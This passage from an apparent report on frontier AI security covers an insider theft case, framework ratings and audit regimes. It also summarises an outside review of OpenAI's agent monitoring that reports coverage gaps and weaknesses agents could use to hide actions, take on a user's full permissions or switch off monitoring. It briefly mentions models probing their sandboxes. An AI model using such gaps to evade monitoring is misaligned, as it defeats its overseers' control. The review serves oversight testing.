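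The signed statement gave Google false reassurance. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he still had the files after signing. A developer has to rely on such statements for material that has already left its systems, but it can search the person's whole upload history on the day it finds the first suspicious file.

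The badge records were misleading too. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance on three days to make it look as though he was at work. Google had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and network login appeared in different places, but according to the indictment, investigators discovered the deception from camera footage.

An authorised test might have exposed the weakness in the upload controls. Google could have given an engineer harmless marked documents and asked them to get the text out using only the ordinary software on a work laptop. Google was at least able to reconstruct the theft afterwards from its logs, which many smaller companies could not have done.

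In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

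On 1 September, the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000, and that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the offence. This is only one case, but a developer shouldn't assume that fear of prison will deter much theft.

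Ding circulated a document to his start-up that claimed "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform". He would have kept that experience even if he had deleted every file. Google learned of the start-up because Ding was publicly looking for investors. Someone who took the same files to a discreet buyer might have gone unnoticed.

### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

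In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, a rare public example of outsiders testing whether a control works. Soni and Mehraj report that the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and produced a 61-page internal report, and that the public received a broad summary of it.

According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model of equal or greater ability. AINews had reported that an earlier OpenAI system missed less than 0.1% of agent activity. The two figures cover different systems and perhaps different kinds of traffic, so both could be right. A reviewer who is told that monitoring covers 99.9% of activity should therefore ask which activity was counted.

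If the monitoring software detects 80% of the misuse it examines, as in the earlier example, it would catch about 75% of all misuse with 94% coverage and 60% with 75% coverage. It would probably catch less of the misuse by a person or model that is trying to hide, since either would prefer to work where there is no monitoring.

The researchers also found weaknesses that agents could, in principle, have used to escape the controls. Besides the exploit that could hide hundreds of actions, they found a possible way for coding agents to use all of their user's permissions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Finding these weaknesses didn't show that any agent had used them.

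OpenAI's patches exist and may work, but nobody outside the company has yet checked them. The findings are also dated, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

### Ratings of the written frameworks

Most outsiders can't test a developer's systems, so they have to judge its documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most systematic attempt. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

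Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

The governance scores are the most relevant to access control. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Phrases such as "may consider" often left it unclear whether a company had promised anything. A reviewer can't test a promise to consider pausing, because any amount of consideration would fulfill it.

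Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written frameworks, not their practices, so a company with excellent security and a short framework could score badly. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that their criteria cover whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The benchmark is also demanding, because the comparison industries have had decades to develop their practices. Several companies have changed their frameworks since the study. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the companies' promises were vague, but they are poor evidence of how secure any company is.

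### Expert estimates of security levels

No frontier developer has published an independent test showing which RAND security level (SL) it meets, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much lower.

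Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, so she knows more than most outsiders. She also wants them to spend more on security, and she described the figures as her own estimate of something nobody states publicly. The estimate predates the 2026 incidents and the tightening that followed. If it was right at the time, many developers were only beginning to reach the first level on RAND's scale that covers insiders.

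### Self-checks, private audits and government inspections

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, draws on case studies of seven US regimes that make companies meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that such regimes need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

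They then sketched four arrangements for AI. The ratings in the last three rows are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Self-regulation with government help | Industry certification | Authorisation for federal use | Government-enforced standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that choose to | Companies that volunteer | Companies that want federal business | Every high-risk developer |
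| Who checks | Each company | A private auditor, then an industry committee | A private assessor | Government inspectors, who also try to break in |
| Penalty | None beyond lost business | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Loss of the authorisation | Rising penalties, suspension of operations |
| Security achieved | Low | Medium-low | Medium | High |
| Likelihood of compliance | Low | Medium-low | Medium | High |
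| Burden on companies | Low | Low | Medium | High |

A company's own staff can check its controls most often and most cheaply. They know which systems are awkward, and they can read restricted material without adding an outsider to the access list. But they work for the executives whose decisions they may have to criticise. An internal auditor can do so at less personal risk if they report to the board and their pay doesn't depend on a release date.

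Private auditors bring experience from other companies, but the company they assess usually chooses them, pays them or controls what they see. Even METR, which takes no payment for this work, couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the pilot's public summary. Certification also gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because companies may avoid hiring an auditor known for refusing to certify.

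Government inspectors can arrive without notice, as they can at a laboratory that holds select agents, and a company can't replace them with friendlier ones. They may also know from secret intelligence how foreign agencies attack AI companies. However, they need rare skills that frontier developers pay very well for, and an agency that holds every company's list of unfixed weaknesses would need excellent security.

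These checks work better together. A company could test every week whether former employees' logins still work and hire an auditor to repeat a sample of those tests each year. Inspectors could then spend their limited time checking the auditor's work and attempting the hardest break-ins. None of the three can show how far an idea has spread, though. Ideas can't be weighed like nuclear fuel, so an AI inspector can verify only who was allowed to read a method and how carefully the company chose them.

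### Should security standards be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory standards is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose a control costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance that someone steals the weights from 3% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the control saves the developer an average of $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the control saves an average of $205 million a year in total. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of the harm falls on other people.

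Competition makes this worse, because a developer that slows its research for security may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule that binds every leading developer reduces that disadvantage, at least within one country. Mitch and colleagues also think government enforcement has the greatest potential to produce defences against states. A voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough for companies to join.

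Opponents reply that strict requirements could slow innovation, keep small firms out and weaken US companies against foreign rivals. Mitch and colleagues consider these real risks. Technical rules also go out of date. A standard written in early 2025 might have covered laptops in detail but included little about models that look for holes in their own sandboxes. RAND's experts also disagreed deeply about which measures would stop the strongest attackers, so a law that required SL5 could force companies to buy expensive protection that doesn't work.

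California's law shows how a light mandate can fail. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The safest response for a company's lawyers is to promise less. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of training, since it would pay for only 20 hours at the $50,000 an hour assumed earlier for a cluster.

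The case for requiring tests is stronger than the case for requiring particular technologies. A law could require the largest developers to rehearse a stop every quarter, let independent testers try to remove dummy weights, and report the results and their slowest revocations to a government body. These rules would let engineers choose their methods and would go out of date more slowly than a list of approved products. Setting the threshold by risk would spare most small firms, in line with the proportionality principle that Mitch and colleagues draw from the existing regimes.

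Companies would learn to prepare for these tests, as car makers have prepared for emissions tests. The inspector should therefore choose the date, the job to stop and the account the tester starts from, and shouldn't announce any of them in advance.
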